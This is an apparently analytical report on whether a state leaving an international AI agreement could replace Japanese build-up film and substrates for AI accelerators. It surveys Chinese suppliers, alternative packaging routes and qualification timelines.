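In May 2025 the United States told makers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. The magnets are used in motors throughout the car industry. Suzuki had to halt production of its Swift small car in late May, less than two months after China introduced its export controls.

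Europe had a similar experience later that year. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, at the end of September. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant within days, and carmakers warned of stoppages. On 19 November, the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control.

Beijing will also accept some harm to its own industry. *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that from 8 September importers of Japanese dichlorosilane had to leave cash deposits of up to 99.2% with Chinese customs. Chipmakers use this gas to lay down thin films of silicon and other materials, and Japan is the leading producer of the purest kind, so Chinese factories bear part of the cost. Beijing calls the measure provisional and says that Japanese exporters have been dumping the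 chemical. Chan and Yamaguchi connect the case to the dispute over Taiwan. The measure was probably not a response to the film cut, since China opened the investigation in January, seven months before that cut came to light.

Some controls have survived retaliation for years. ASML has not shipped an EUV machine to China since the Dutch government withheld a licence in 2019, and Western export bans on Russia have been in force since 2022. The EUV ban was easier to sustain because no Chinese factory had one of the machines, so it interrupted no existing production. The governments that supported the bans on Russia saw the war as a threat to themselves. Members of an AI agreement might see a state that had just broken it in the same way, and would then tolerate more retaliation than they did over design software.

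A target with large stocks has an advantage in timing. A shortage of magnets stopped a car plant in under two months, whereas a state with a year's supply of film in its freezers would not run short for a year. Japan and its partners would therefore run short first, and would have to endure the shortage for many months before the ban began to work. They could use a withdrawing state's notice period to build up their own stocks of rare earths, which keep far longer than film. If the withdrawing state exported nothing that the others badly needed, they could maintain the ban indefinitely.

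## Which other films and substrate makers could step in?

At least six Chinese companies are developing build-up film, but none appears to sell it in volume for AI accelerators. China's substrate makers are further ahead. Shennan Circuits mass-produces substrates with up to 22 layers, and Fastprint has spent RMB 3 billion on a factory that still has few orders. If China lost access to Ajinomoto's film, it would probably still have the capacity to make some large substrates, but it would lack a proven film to use in them.

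China is the main case here because the evidence about it is the most extensive. The United States, which might also withdraw, has almost no factories that make large organic substrates in volume.

### Japanese and Taiwanese films

Ajinomoto's most established rivals are also Japanese, so the same export ban could cover them. *华正新材 (603186)* (杨, 袁 and 杨, 2026), a report from the broker Shenwan Hongyuan, lists Sekisui Chemical and Taiyo Ink among the companies trying to enter the market or already making small amounts of similar film.

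Taiyo's Zaristo 125G has a thermal expansion between those of Ajinomoto's GX-T31 and GX92. Sekisui sells low-loss films for the same kind of substrate. Both companies could probably expand if customers asked them to, but Palliser Capital says no rival to Ajinomoto has a qualified product for high-end AI data centres.

Japan could ban all build-up film, whoever made it. It could also ban solder resist, the protective coating on the outside of a finished substrate, which is Taiyo's main business. The Japanese rivals would be more useful to a withdrawing state before the ban, when the state's factories could buy the rivals' film openly, learn to process something other than ABF, and perhaps hire some of the rivals' engineers.

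Taiwan's WaferChem sells a film it calls Taiwan Build-up Film, or TBF. Taiwan would probably join an embargo too, which leaves the mainland Chinese makers.

| Film maker | Home | Stage by late 2026 | Available to China after a cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajinomoto | Japan | High volume, including accelerators | No |
| Sekisui Chemical | Japan | Small sales | No |
| Taiyo Ink | Japan | Small sales | No |
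| WaferChem | Taiwan | Trials or small batches | Probably not |
| Wazam | China | Customer trials | Yes |
| Shengyi, Tianhe Defense, Wuhan Sanxuan, Guangdong Yipasi, Shenzhen Niufeisi | China | Trials or small batches | Yes |

### Wazam's CBF

Zhejiang Wazam New Materials is a laminate maker in Hangzhou with about 2.8% of the world market for the copper-clad sheets used in circuit boards. In 2022 it began developing a film called CBF (Creative Build-up Film) with a research institute in Shenzhen, and the two set up a joint company that July.

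According to 杨 and colleagues, Wazam said in its report for the first half of 2025 that it had a series of films for computing chips and that China's main substrate makers were verifying them. To verify a film, a substrate maker runs it through its own process and tests the results. A film can spend years at this stage and still fail. The broker adds that Wazam's Hangzhou plant can deliver batch orders, but cites no actual orders. The broker also lists large-volume delivery of CBF as a future event that could lift the share price.

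Wazam is more cautious in its own filings than the broker is. 华正新材's *2025年年度报告摘要*, a summary of its annual report, lists the materials that were gradually reaching stable production and delivery. These include laminates made with BT resin, which go into substrate cores, but not CBF. 华正新材's *2026 年度向特定对象发行 A 股股票募集说明书* (2026), a share prospectus from July, describes CBF as a recent focus of research and development. Both filings describe the film's electrical properties, expansion and adhesion to copper favorably, but neither gives figures to compare with Ajinomoto's.

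Wazam's accounts also imply a rough ceiling on its CBF sales. Its main business brought in RMB 4,265 million in 2025. By the broker's percentages, laminates, heat-conducting materials and composites made up about RMB 4,212 million of that, which leaves about RMB 53 million ($7.5 million) for everything else, including a film that Wazam sells to battery makers. If all of it were CBF sold at $51 per square metre, the lowest of the ABF price estimates, Wazam would have sold about 150,000 square metres, compared with the 380,000 needed for a million large accelerators and their supporting chips. Actual CBF sales were probably far smaller, although the ceiling would not hold if Wazam counted CBF as a laminate.

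Wazam is raising up to RMB 1.2 billion from investors, but none of it is for CBF. RMB 1 billion will pay for a laminate factory and the rest is working capital. Wazam may not expect large CBF orders soon, or it may be able to fund film capacity itself because that capacity is cheap. Wazam has taken full ownership of the joint company. 华正新材's *2024 年年度报告* (2025) calls it a majority-owned subsidiary, while the 2026 prospectus calls it wholly owned. Wazam may have bought out its partner because the film was going well, or the partner may have wanted to leave.

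Wazam's low-expansion laminate for large chips entered customer trials in 2023 and won its first small orders in 2025. If its CBF film took as long from mid-2025, small orders would arrive around mid-2027. Wazam can probably make rolls of usable film already, but there is no public sign that a customer has chosen the film for a large processor.

### The other Chinese films

Yang and colleagues list five more mainland companies. The largest is Shengyi Technology, another laminate maker, whose 2025 revenue of RMB 28.4 billion was more than six times Wazam's. Tianhe Defense is a military electronics company in Xi'an. The other three, Wuhan Sanxuan, Guangdong Yipasi and Shenzhen Niufeisi, are smaller specialists. Zhongtai Securities reported in late November 2026 that a few Chinese films had reached small-batch sales, so one of these companies may be ahead of Wazam.

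A government could pay substrate factories to test all six films at once rather than pick one in advance. No commercial customer would do that while Ajinomoto was still delivering. Ajinomoto's reported 30% cut in August has already given Chinese factories a reason to start testing.

The quantity of film should be a smaller problem than its quality. A coating machine that makes film half a metre wide at a slow 5 metres a minute, for 6,000 hours a year, would coat 900,000 square metres. That is enough for 2.4 million large accelerators and their supporting chips, or more than a million even if inspectors rejected half the film. One or two working lines would therefore supply a large programme. Wazam already makes other films for batteries and electronics.

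A withdrawing state could also accept a film worse than ABF, which would mean lower yields, slower links or smaller packages. Commercial buyers have little reason to do this, because a cheaper film would save them almost nothing. The slow commercial progress of Chinese films is therefore better evidence about buyers' incentives than about whether the films could work at all.

### Chinese makers of large substrates

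Shennan Circuits, a state-controlled company in Shenzhen, has the strongest public record. It opened a substrate plant in Guangzhou in late 2023, and by August 2025 the plant could mass-produce film-based substrates with up to 20 layers. SMM's *Shennan Circuits Reports Strong PCB, Packaging Substrate Business Growth & Project Progress* (2026) reported in May that Shennan could mass-produce substrates with up to 22 layers, while versions with 24 or more were still in development and sampling.

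Twenty-two layers would be more than enough for Nvidia's Hopper and would probably be enough for Blackwell, although the highest estimate of Blackwell's layer count is slightly above that. It would not be enough for Vera Rubin. Yield also depends as much on a substrate's area as on its layer count, so a plant that can make 22-layer substrates for small chips may still struggle to make one 100 millimetres square.

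Fastprint (兴森快捷) is more open about its difficulties. It announced its Guangzhou project for large film-based substrates in February 2022 and had spent RMB 3.04 billion on it by June 2026. It says it has the skills, capacity and yield to begin volume production, but it had not yet done so on a large scale. Running the project cost RMB 329 million in the first half of 2026, about three times the whole company's net profit.

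The subsidiary that appears to run the factory lost RMB 273 million on revenue of RMB 33 million in those six months. At $100 to $400 per substrate, that revenue would equal 11,500 to 46,000 large substrates, though some of it probably came from samples and smaller products. But Fastprint's revenue from all its chip substrates rose 67% to RMB 1.2 billion, mainly because of small substrates for memory and radio chips.

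Fastprint blames slow customer certification for the low use of its new lines, but says sample orders have grown sharply and more of them are for large, many-layered substrates. The idle lines would help a withdrawing state. Ibiden's expansion plans imply roughly one yen of extra annual sales for each yen invested, partly through higher prices. At half that ratio, Fastprint's investment could support about RMB 1.5 billion of sales a year, or half a million substrates at $400 each.

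That estimate assumes a normal yield, which Fastprint (兴森快捷) may not reach. The company says only that its yield is improving, but it previously told investors that yield was above 85% for many-layered substrates. If that figure applied to a 12-layer, Hopper-sized substrate, the same rate of flaws would give yields of 69% for Blackwell and 45% for an 18-layer substrate of 10,000 square millimetres. Each good substrate of that large size would then use about 0.53 square metres of film, compared with 0.34 at a 70% yield.

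A government could order chip designers to skip certification, but that would risk expensive failures. If a weak substrate cracks after assembly, the far more valuable logic chips and memory on it are usually lost too. A state short of HBM would therefore have good reason to test its substrates properly, even during a race.

The third Chinese maker, Access Semiconductor in Zhuhai, began in 2006 as a venture with an Israeli technology company. It is best known for small coreless substrates for radio and power chips, and it moved into film-based substrates for processors in the early 2020s. Access has useful experience with fine copper structures, but public evidence that it can make accelerator-sized substrates is weaker than the evidence for Shennan.

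Neither Shennan nor Fastprint is putting most of its new money into large substrates. Shennan Circuits' *Feasibility Analysis Report on the Use of Raised Funds* proposes raising up to RMB 4.88 billion for a circuit-board plant in Wuxi and working capital. Fastprint's *Feasibility Analysis Report on the 2026 Private Placement of A-Shares* proposes raising up to RMB 3.9 billion, partly for chip substrates but also for boards used in optical modules. This makes commercial sense because circuit boards for AI servers were selling well in 2026. A government that wanted much more large-substrate capacity would therefore have to pay for it.

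### Foreign-owned factories in China

The withdrawing state could also seize foreign-owned factories. Austria's AT&S has made chip substrates in Chongqing since 2016 and later added lines there for large film-based ones. Taiwan's Nan Ya PCB makes film-based substrates in Kunshan, and an affiliate of the Taiwanese circuit-board maker Zhen Ding makes them in Shenzhen. These plants have supplied demanding foreign customers, so they may be better at making large substrates than some Chinese-owned plants.

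A seizure would give the state working presses, laser drills and plating lines, a mostly local workforce that knows how to run them, and whatever film was in the freezers. If a plant used 500,000 square metres of film a year and kept three months' stock, that would be 125,000 square metres, enough for about 330,000 large accelerators and their supporting chips. Some of this film would be the wrong grade, and the owners could run down their stocks once the state announced that it was leaving.

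The state would get no new film, and the plants' process settings would suit ABF better than a Chinese substitute. It would also lose help from head office, service visits from equipment makers and access to any software the owners ran from abroad. The plants would then have to switch from foreign designs to Chinese accelerators, which would require new patterns, test programs and trial runs.

The dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia showed how much a local plant can depend on its foreign owner. In October 2025, Nexperia's European head office stopped sending silicon wafers to its packaging plant in Dongguan. The Chinese side still had the building, machines and workers, but it had to draw on its stocks and look for wafers in China. A seized substrate plant would face a similar problem with film, but it would have fewer Chinese suppliers to turn to than the Dongguan plant had for wafers.

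Fastprint bought Ibiden's Beijing plant in 2023. The plant mainly makes circuit boards for phones, so the purchase gave Fastprint experienced staff but little capacity for accelerator substrates.

### Huawei's substrates

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI accelerators, does not disclose who makes the substrates for its chips. Teardowns of its Ascend chips have found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, but public accounts of them don't include the substrate maker's name. Chinese investors often assume that Shennan and Fastprint supply the substrates, because both have long sold circuit boards to Chinese telecoms companies. That assumption is plausible but unconfirmed.

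Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026. Fastprint's revenue from large substrates is too low for it to be the main supplier, so most of the substrates probably come from Shennan, from foreign or foreign-owned plants, or from stock. If Shennan makes them, China already has one factory producing accelerator substrates at a useful scale. If foreign or foreign-owned plants make them, a cut-off would hit Huawei immediately unless it had stored finished substrates.

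The design of the 910C also affects which films would work. Analysts believe it has two silicon interposers side by side on one organic substrate, so signals between its two halves have to pass through the substrate's wiring. If so, a film with high dielectric loss would slow the link between the two halves as well as the links to other chips. If each accelerator needed 0.14 square metres of film, as Blackwell does, 600,000 of them would need 84,000 square metres. At 0.34 square metres each, they would need about 200,000. A single coating line could easily supply either amount, if its film is good enough.

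### What the substitutes still import

A state that uses a Chinese film still depends on foreign suppliers if the film's ingredients come from Japan. 华正新材 says it is working with leading suppliers to replace imported raw materials for its packaging products, so some of those materials were still foreign in July 2026. The table gives the general position for the main inputs.

| Input | Main foreign sources | Position in China |
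|---|---|---|
| Ordinary epoxy resin | Many countries | Large domestic output |
| Low-loss resins and hardeners | Japan, Europe | A few makers, including Sichuan's Dongcai |
| Fine round silica powder | Admatechs and Denka, Japan | Novoray sells it for chip packaging |
| Film-coating machines | Japan | Many battery-coating machines; less experience with very clean, thin film |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo, Japan | Grace Fabric and Taishan Fiberglass have started supplying |
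| Laser drills | Mitsubishi Electric and Via Mechanics, Japan | Han's CNC makes them, mostly for coarser boards |

The chemicals would be easy to stockpile because the amounts are small. A million large accelerators and their supporting chips need 380,000 square metres of film, which at 30 micrometres thick contains 11.4 cubic metres of resin and silica. If silica fills 45 to 60% of that volume, the film needs 11 to 15 tonnes of silica and about 6 or 7 tonnes of resin and hardener. Even if the maker wasted two-thirds of its material, the total would be around 60 tonnes, or three lorry loads.

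These ingredients also keep much longer than the film. Dry silica does not expire, and resin lasts far longer before it is mixed with the hardener. A state could therefore avoid the shelf life that limits a stockpile of ABF by storing several years of ingredients and making fresh film as needed, but only if it had developed and tested its own film before it left.

Cores are harder to make from scratch. 杨 and colleagues report that three Japanese companies supply over 90% of the world's BT resin, which is common in cores. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical invented the resin and its patents have expired, but rival versions are still not as good. Wazam makes BT laminates, but according to the broker it had only 0.4% of the 2024 market for substrate laminates, or about $3.7 million of sales. The broker also says a shortage of looms is limiting the supply of ordinary glass cloth, so a Chinese company with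 the right glass may still have trouble weaving enough of it. A state could avoid most of these problems by stockpiling finished cores.

Machines are the hardest input to replace quickly. Laser sources, mirrors and control boards eventually fail, even in the machines China already has. The state could stockpile spare parts or take them from less important lines. It would have more trouble adding new lines, because Chinese drills would need their own trials on both the new film and the new cores. If a substrate failed those trials, engineers would find it harder to tell whether the film, the core or the drill was at fault.

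## Can accelerators be packaged without this film?

A country without build-up film could still package accelerators, but in the first year it would probably have to make them smaller and connect them with slower links. The most practical emergency design puts one logic chip on a laminate of resin and glass cloth, which factories already use to make substrates for simpler chips. Most glass substrates still contain the film, though they attract far more attention than this design.

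| Route | Film in the package | Position in late 2026 | Use within a year of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass core | Usually as much as before | Samples and customer tests | Unlikely |
| Interposer soldered to the circuit board | None | Engineering samples | Perhaps, with coarse contacts |
| Fan-out wiring | None, if no substrate lies below it | Common in phones and as an interposer | Small numbers, on existing lines |
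| Ceramic | None | Mature for radio parts | Small numbers |
| Laminate | None | Mature for smaller chips | Yes, with a redesigned package |
| Wafer-scale processor | None | On sale | Only if a design already exists |
| Smaller package with film | Slightly less | Mature | Yes |

The last column is a rough judgement. It assumes that the state has the relevant factories and would skip some of the testing a commercial buyer would demand. Glass cores, fine-line direct mounting and large ceramic substrates would all need new or heavily refitted factories, and the remaining members could withhold the machines.

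### Glass cores

A glass core replaces the stiff sheet in the middle of a substrate. The factory uses a laser to weaken the glass where each hole will go, then etches out the holes and fills them with copper. It adds wiring on both faces much as it would on an organic core. The process chart in SEMI's *Glass Core Substrates* (2026) still includes build-up film lamination, followed by the usual drilling, cleaning and plating.

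In January 2026, Intel showed a sample glass-core substrate measuring 78 by 77 millimetres, with ten wiring layers on each side of the glass, according to eeNews Europe's *Intel outlines thick core glass substrate concept for AI data centre packaging*. The newsletter writer Jin says in *Glass Core Substrate Sector Research* that ABF or a similar film insulates those layers. Twenty layers of film that size total 0.12 square metres before waste, the same as in an organic substrate with as many layers. Some designs also use uncured ABF to glue several sheets of glass together.

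A glass substrate without film is possible in principle. *Next Generation Advanced Substrate Technologies for Heterogeneous Integration* (van Eisden, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), a review of substrate materials, lists photosensitive resins, which a factory patterns with light, as another way to insulate the wiring on glass. A state that tried this would have to get two unfamiliar materials, the glass and the resin, working at once. Glass would also end the state's need for low-expansion glass cloth, but the state could have met that need by stockpiling finished cores.

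Glass is attractive mainly because it bends less than organic substrates. Jin reports an Intel comparison in which a glass package bent by about 20 micrometres and an organic one of the same size by about 50. Yip and colleagues measured nearly 200 micrometres in a slightly larger organic package, so Intel may have tested substrates without chips or used a different method. Long links between chips also carry data faster on glass. In the worst case modelled in *FoldedHexaTorus*, they keep 66% of their maximum data rate on glass and 47% on an organic substrate.

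Glass also cracks. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the packaging company STATS ChipPAC of glass-core packages 74 millimetres square. Packages with bare edges failed every part of the trial, while those with coated edges passed. Intel has run a half-metre glass panel through production lines built for organic substrates, so a state that mastered the process could probably reuse much of its existing organic-substrate equipment.

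No commercial product had a glass core in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Glass substrate roadmaps examined*. Absolics, a South Korean-owned company with a plant in Georgia, US, was the closest to production. It had planned to start mass production in early 2024 and now aims for the end of 2026. TrendForce's *SKC Said to Speed Glass Substrate Mass Production by Year-End* (2026) reported in May that Absolics was still stabilising its yield. Samsung Electro-Mechanics is aiming for late 2027 and Japan's Dai Nippon Printing for fiscal 2028, while the Chinese display maker BOE is producing samples on a pilot line. SEMI expects limited production from around 2028.

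Glass interposers are a separate product, and they usually sit on an ordinary organic substrate that contains the film. They also run hotter than silicon interposers, because silicon conducts heat about 130 times better than glass (Sharma, Doppa and colleagues, 2025, *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer*).

### Soldering the interposer to the circuit board

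Nvidia is developing a design called Chip-on-Wafer-on-PCB (CoWoP) that leaves out the package substrate. The interposer goes straight onto the server's circuit board, and the board needs much finer copper lines than usual. The trade magazine I-Connect007 says this shortens the connections and reduces signal loss, but gives the board maker more of the difficult work. Faults would also cost more, because the factory could no longer test a finished package before soldering it to an expensive board.

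The idea has moved slowly. TrendForce's *CoWoP* reported in July 2025 that circuit-board makers were sceptical and that brokers did not expect Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to use the design. A month later, engineering samples of the boards had reached testing, according to Wang's *Nvidia's CoWoP PCB architecture targets ABF substrates but faces warpage risk*. By March 2026, Nvidia had cut its list of board partners to three, according to Wang's *Nvidia narrows CoWoP PCB partners to three amid advanced packaging crunch*. No product using the design seems to have shipped.

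China has a large circuit-board industry and is working on the same idea. WUS Printed Circuit plans to invest up to $300 million in a development project in Jiangsu province that covers CoWoP, according to I-Connect007. But advanced boards can be hard to make even without chips soldered directly to them. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, July 2026) relayed a SemiAnalysis report that attributed the delay to a circuit board inside the rack. Nvidia replied only that its roadmap was intact.

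A cruder version already works on a small scale in the Occamy research processor. At Occamy's pad spacing of 650 micrometres, an interposer 50 millimetres square would have room for about 5,900 pads. That may be enough for signals, because memory traffic stays inside the interposer and an accelerator's fast external links need only a few hundred wires.

Those pads would also have to carry the chip's current, which is perhaps 800 amperes for a Hopper-class chip. If 2,500 pads supplied the current and another 2,500 returned it, each would carry about 0.3 amperes, which a solder joint of that size should handle. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) cites projections of 2,000 amperes or more per processor by 2028, which would be at least 0.8 amperes per pad with the same number of pads.

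Bigger joints also tolerate more movement. The corners of a 50-millimetre die could shift 64 micrometres during cooling, about a fifth of the height of a 300-micrometre joint. An existing board factory could attempt this design within a year, but there is little evidence on how long such joints would last under a large, hot accelerator.

### Fan-out wiring

In fan-out packaging, the factory sets chips in moulded resin and connects them with thin layers of copper, insulated with polyimide or a similar resin. The factory usually applies this insulation as a liquid and opens holes in it with light, so the process needs neither build-up film nor a laser drill. Van Eisden and colleagues report line widths and gaps of 2 micrometres, compared with 9 and 12 on current organic substrates.

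In most AI accelerators that use fan-out wiring, such as those packaged with TSMC's CoWoS-R, the wiring replaces the silicon interposer but still sits on a substrate made with build-up film. To avoid the film, a state would have to attach the fan-out package directly to a circuit board, as phone makers often do with their processors.

Power delivery is the main obstacle to replacing the substrate with fan-out wiring in a large accelerator. The copper in fan-out wiring is perhaps 3 micrometres thick, compared with about 15 in a substrate, so a line of the same width has about five times the resistance. Adding layers would help, but Ahmad and colleagues describe eight as the near-term limit for CoWoS-R.

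Fan-out is closer to volume production than glass. Some companies now make it on large rectangular panels, and *FOPLP leads production as CoPoS advances glass packaging* (Kuo, 2026) reported in August that this method was ahead of TSMC's planned panel packaging with glass. China's largest chip-packaging company, JCET, already has fan-out lines that could make small numbers of accelerators. But fan-out uses photosensitive polyimide, and Japanese companies such as Toray and Asahi Kasei are major suppliers of it, so an embargo could cover that too.

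### Ceramic

Ceramic packages held most high-end processors until the 1990s. To make one, a factory makes holes in soft sheets of unfired ceramic, prints metal wiring on the sheets, stacks them and fires the stack at 850 to 900°C. It can inspect every sheet before stacking and discard a faulty one without losing the whole substrate.

IBM's z900 mainframe, launched in 2000, had 35 chips on a module 127 millimetres square with about 100 ceramic layers. Ceramic can therefore support a large, power-hungry computer, although IBM made these modules in small numbers and sold the machines at high prices.

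Van Eisden and colleagues say that printed lines on ceramic are 30 to 50 micrometres wide and that manufacturers struggle to make ceramic packages larger than 80 to 100 millimetres. Most ceramic panels are only 150 or 200 millimetres square, because the material shrinks when fired. A 200-millimetre panel holds at most four Blackwell-sized substrates. At 80% yield, substrates for a million accelerators a year would take about 310,000 panels, or 860 a day.

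China has big ceramic-package makers, such as Chaozhou Three-Circle, but they mostly make small parts. They might supply a small emergency programme within a year, while a large one would need new production lines. Ceramic's thermal expansion is closer to silicon's than an organic substrate's is, so it bends less under the chips. It matches the circuit board less well, so a large package might need a socket or tall solder columns to keep its joints with the board from cracking.

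### Laminates of resin and glass cloth

Many memory and radio chips sit on substrates that contain no build-up film. Shennan Circuits and Fastprint both make these substrates in volume. A thin sheet of resin-soaked glass cloth insulates each wiring layer instead. The glass stiffens the substrate, but it is harder to drill than resin, so the holes tend to be larger and rougher. Jin describes a similar trade-off in a product that combines ABF with glass cloth, where the combination resists cracks better but makes fine features harder to form.

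A laminate factory that could make 25-micrometre lines with 25-micrometre gaps would fit 20 lines into a millimetre, compared with 48 at the 9-micrometre lines and 12-micrometre gaps that van Eisden and colleagues report. A design with six layers of signal wiring at the finer spacing would need about fourteen at the coarser spacing to carry the same connections.

The space between solder bumps may be a tighter limit. Bumps spaced 130 micrometres centre to centre, on pads 80 micrometres wide, leave a 50-micrometre gap between pads. A 25-micrometre line with equal clearance on each side needs 75 micrometres, so it doesn't fit. With 200-micrometre spacing and 100-micrometre pads, one line would fit, but the same area would hold only 42% as many bumps.

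The state could make this change by redesigning the underside of the interposer and leaving the logic chip and memory unchanged. Interposers use much older manufacturing processes than logic chips, so a new one might take months rather than the years a new logic chip would take. The approach would be a poor fit for Huawei's Ascend 910C if, as analysts believe, its two halves communicate through the substrate.

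The flattest laminates depend on cloth and resin that are mostly Japanese, so a state relying on its own materials would have another reason to keep the package small.

### Silicon fabrics and wafer-scale processors

Silicon can replace the organic substrate altogether. The survey *Wafer-scale Computing* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a silicon interconnect fabric, in which bare chips sit close together on a silicon wafer that carries the wiring between them. The American company Cerebras leaves the chips uncut and sells a single processor the size of a wafer. Tesla's Dojo system joined 25 chips, each 645 square millimetres, into one tile.

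The Cerebras design also avoids HBM by keeping its working memory on the wafer. That would help a state short of both film and HBM, but the third-generation Cerebras processor has only 44 gigabytes of this memory. The same wafer might yield 40 good Hopper-sized chips, which could have 3,200 gigabytes of HBM between them.

Wafer-scale processors need spare circuits to work around manufacturing faults, as well as their own power, cooling and software. Cerebras was founded in 2016 and unveiled its first one in 2019. *Wafer-scale Computing* comes mostly from researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so China has expertise in the field. A state would still need a finished design at the cut-off to produce anything useful within a year.

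Ordinary-sized chips can keep their memory on the chip too, which allows a simpler package. SemiAnalysis says such chips from the American company Groq answer individual users very quickly but handle less work in total, because the model fills most of their memory. Groq's first chip had 230 megabytes of memory, so storing a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 4,300 of them.

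### A smaller package and more chips

A state planning to make 100,000 Blackwell-like accelerators, each with two logic chips, could instead put the same chips into 200,000 packages the size of Hopper's, each with half the memory and half the external link speed. The cluster could do as much arithmetic as before, and each package would bend about half as much.

Replacing 100,000 large accelerators with 200,000 small ones saves little or no build-up film if the small ones are still packaged with it. At 0.14 square metres for each large accelerator and 0.053 for each small one, film use falls from 14,000 to 10,600 square metres. But if each small accelerator needs as many host and switch chips as a large one did, the extra chips use another 4,400 square metres, which is more than the 3,400 saved. The benefit comes from putting the smaller package on a laminate, which uses no film.

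The cost is slower communication. During training, accelerators repeatedly combine partial results, and in a common method each one sends nearly the same amount of data however many share the work. With half the link speed, each exchange takes about twice as long. If the original cluster spent a share f of its time waiting for data and the links became k times slower, training would take

1 + (k − 1) × f

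times as long. The table also shows links at a quarter of the original speed, in case the coarser laminate wiring halved the speed again.

| Time spent waiting in the original cluster | Output lost at half the link speed | Output lost at a quarter of the link speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 23% |
| 20% | 17% | 38% |
| 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 67% | 40% | 67% |

The 67% case comes from Hu and colleagues' model of GPT-3 training on 16,384 H100s. In the model, raising the link speed from 900 gigabytes to 2 terabytes a second cut the training time by 36.9%. If the faster link reduced only the waiting time, it cut that time by 55%, so waiting must have made up 67% of the original training time.

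That is probably too pessimistic, because engineers can arrange the work to suit the links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. DeepSeek avoided the most communication-heavy way of splitting a model across chips. A state that did the same would probably lose 10 to 40% of its output. To make up the loss, it would need 11 to 67% more accelerators, including the logic chips and memory in them.

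Film could still limit the cluster because the host and switch chips need it. The original 100,000 accelerators and their supporting chips would need 18,400 square metres of film. If small accelerators were packaged on laminate instead, the same amount of film would be enough for the supporting chips of about 420,000 of them. With a 38% loss, those would do the work of about 130,000 of the original accelerators. The state could stretch the film supply further by taking host processors from existing servers or having each host processor manage more accelerators.

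## How long does it take to qualify a substitute?

In an emergency, a state would probably need about nine months to bring a film already in customer trials into regular production. A new film would take about eighteen months, and a new substrate maker about sixteen. These are the author's estimates, because companies publish very little about how long qualification takes. The formal reliability tests last only one to three months. Engineers spend most of the remaining time adjusting the process, repeating failed trials and raising the yield.

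### From film sample to volume production

The usual reliability tests come from JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body. JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018) lists substrate material among the changes that call for new tests. JEDEC issued a newer edition in August 2025, so some figures may have changed.

The table covers a new film at a factory that already makes large substrates. Both columns of times are the author's estimates, and the emergency minimum assumes that nothing fails. The periods in the published figures only roughly match the stages.

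| Stage | Normal time | Emergency minimum | Published figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen film samples | 1–3 months | 2 weeks | Ajinomoto developed its first film in 4 months |
| Tune the factory's process | 4–9 months | 1–2 months | Wazam's low-expansion laminate took about 2 years from customer trials to small orders |
| Build test packages | 2–3 months | 3 weeks | Buyers waited 14 weeks or more for substrates after a 2020 factory fire |
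| Run reliability tests | 2–3 months | 4–5 weeks | 1,000 hours, or 1,500–2,300 temperature cycles |
| Try real chips | 3–6 months | 4 weeks | 48–168 hours for JEDEC's early-failure test |
| Pilot production | 3–6 months | 3 weeks | – |
| Ramp up | 6–12 months | 5 weeks | AT&S took about a year from opening its Kulim factory to volume production |

Screening starts with small pieces of film. A laboratory measures their expansion, signal loss and adhesion to copper, then presses, drills and cleans them as a factory would. Testing a batch takes days, and a batch can include many films. Ajinomoto created its film in four months, which is a rough guide to how quickly a good team can create a new one.

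Tuning takes longer because the settings depend on one another. Engineers can settle most of them on panels with one or two film layers, which take a few days to make, but bending and misalignment show up fully only in a full stack. A panel with eight film layers on each side needs about 30 hours of timed treatment, plus drilling, inspection and waiting. If each panel takes two weeks in total, a factory that tries one recipe at a time gets 26 attempts a year. According to Quartr, Ajinomoto works with chip companies and substrate makers from an early stage, and its technical staff help solve problems at customers' sites. A rival without that access learns about its film's faults late and second-hand.

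The factory then builds test packages the size of the planned accelerator, usually with dummy chips. The dummy chips contain only loops of wiring, which run down through the solder bumps and the substrate and back up. A crack anywhere in a loop raises its resistance. Getting the substrates can take longer than testing them. SEMI reported lead times of at least 14 weeks after the October 2020 fire at a Unimicron plant, but a government could have its own test panels made first.

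Testing with real chips shows whether the fast links and power supply work at full load. In JEDEC's early-failure test, chips run at 125°C or more for two to seven days. If 229 chips finish without a failure, the maker can say with 60% confidence that fewer than 0.4% will fail early. Pilot production supplies enough packages for this kind of test and shows whether the process still works when ordinary shifts run it.

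A commercial supplier must also satisfy the company whose brand is on the finished product. In its July 2026 prospectus, 华正新材 (Wazam) describes customer certification of high-end laminates as complex, strict and long, and says customers rarely change suppliers afterwards.

Several stages can overlap. A factory can tune its process for several films at once and try real chips while the reliability tests are running. It gains little by starting those tests before its process is stable, because JEDEC requires samples from the same site and process as the eventual product. A state that qualified a film at one factory would therefore have to repeat much of the work at another.

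### What the reliability tests involve

| Test | Conditions | JEDEC minimum | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat storage | 150°C | 1,000 hours | 6 weeks |
| Damp heat with voltage | 85°C, 85% humidity | 1,000 hours | 6 weeks |
| Faster damp heat with voltage | 110°C, 85% humidity | 264 hours | 11 days |
| Temperature cycling | 0 to 125°C | 1,500 cycles | 4.5–9 weeks |
| Milder temperature cycling | 0 to 100°C | 2,300 cycles | 7–14 weeks |

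A maker needs to run a heat-storage test, one of the damp-heat tests and a temperature-cycling test over one of the listed ranges. JEDEC also lists harsher cycles that go as low as -65°C, but warns that they may not suit chips mounted on organic substrates.

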